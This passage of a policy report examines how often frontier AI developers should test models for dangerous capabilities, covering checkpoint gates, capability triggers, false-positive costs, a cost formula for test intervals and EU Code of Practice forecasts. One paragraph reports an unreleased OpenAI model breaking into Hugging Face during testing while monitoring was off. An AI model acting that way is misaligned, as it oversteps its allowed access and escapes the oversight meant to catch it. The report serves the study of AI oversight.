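A checkpoint can also serve as a gate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a gate reduces the need for a long lead time, because the next stage of training waits until the safeguards are ready. It still requires tests good enough to show what the current version can do, and a jump in capability within a single stage could cross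 the threshold before the next gate.

**Capability triggers** start a test when a model seems to have improved enough. They respond directly to progress, whatever its cause, but the developer needs some other measurement to notice the improvement. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, starts with cheap preliminary evaluations and has separate measures for frontier models. Starting with cheap evaluations saves money as long as they rarely miss an improvement that matters.

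Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be an especially easy trigger to monitor because developers can calculate it throughout training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to use it with other tests to judge when a model has reached an agreed limit. Howe's results are a reason not to use it alone. Developers calculate perplexity from training loss, and the rule based on training loss gave far less warning than the precursor did.

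The best arrangement probably combines automated tests at every checkpoint, a calendar limit, and a compute trigger. The automated tests would find most jumps soon after they happen. The calendar limit would force a full assessment even when the developer thinks little has changed, and the compute trigger adds protection during long training runs, when the next finished version may be months away.

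### What frequent testing costs

More tests produce more false positives. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in a year is 10% with six-monthly tests, 19% with quarterly ones and 46% with monthly ones. A developer could use the cheap tests only to trigger an expert assessment, and reserve expensive safeguards for models that fail both. The expert assessment adds to the response time, so it has to be quick.

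Testing and monitoring also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on its more capable models, so some of the monitoring compute goes to evaluations.

Tests can be dangerous too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, and that the monitoring was not running on it because the company had underestimated what it could do. A developer that tests more often without securing its test environments gives its models more opportunities to cause harm. Underestimating a model also creates a circular problem, because the developer needs stronger precautions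 during the test but gets the evidence for them from that same test.

A simple calculation balances these costs against the benefit. Let c be the cost of one round of tests, V the loss from a late response and ν the number of indicators that appear per month. The average monthly cost is c/D + νV(1 − P). When D is short compared with the mean lead time, the cheapest interval is about

D ≈ √(2c / (νVλ exp(−λR))).

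Suppose one indicator appears each year, the mean lead time is 7.5 months and the response takes two months. The best interval is about 3.1 months if the loss from a late response is 25 times the cost of a round of tests, and 1.5 months if it is 100 times the cost. (Without the approximation, the results are 3.6 and 1.6 months.) Because the loss has to rise fourfold to halve the interval, a rough estimate of it is enough. The estimate needs to include harm to other people, since the developer's own losses may be far smaller than the total.

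The formula also implies that frequent testing is less worthwhile when a developer is slow to respond to warnings. If responding takes six months instead of two, the best interval between tests is about 30% longer, because more warnings would come too late however quickly the tests found them. A developer that responds slowly should first shorten its response time.

### Timelines under the European code

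The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers for a forecast in addition to tests. Under Measure 1.1 of its safety and security chapter, they estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

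In 2026, the taskforce of signatories discussed how to put this into practice. The European Commission was considering whether to use combined forecasts from across the industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants discussed how to produce and combine the forecasts, and the idea of making them once or twice a year.

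The EU's AI Office, which chairs the taskforce, does not appear to have published detailed guidance on the forecasts since then. The taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with other safety topics, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These included how to use data on deployed models to assess risk, and clauses that let a developer advance its models' capabilities because a competitor may be deploying unsafe ones. The AI Office insisted that developers use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

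One or two forecasts a year would be too few to serve as warnings by themselves. The three finished spells in the threshold record lasted 62, 87 and 142 days. A yearly forecast made on a random date would have had a 17%, 24% and 39% chance, respectively, of falling within them, and a six-monthly one a 34%, 48% and 78% chance. A forecast can predict a crossing before any indicator appears, but when one appears, the developer should update the forecast without waiting for the next scheduled date.

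A median alone may make a lead time sound more comfortable than it is. The threshold record's constant-hazard median is 8.9 months, but the same model gives a 32% chance of a crossing within five months, which is how long quarterly tests and a two-month response could take together. The AI Office could ask each developer for the probability of a crossing within its own D + R, and for evidence of how long its last set of safeguards took to build.
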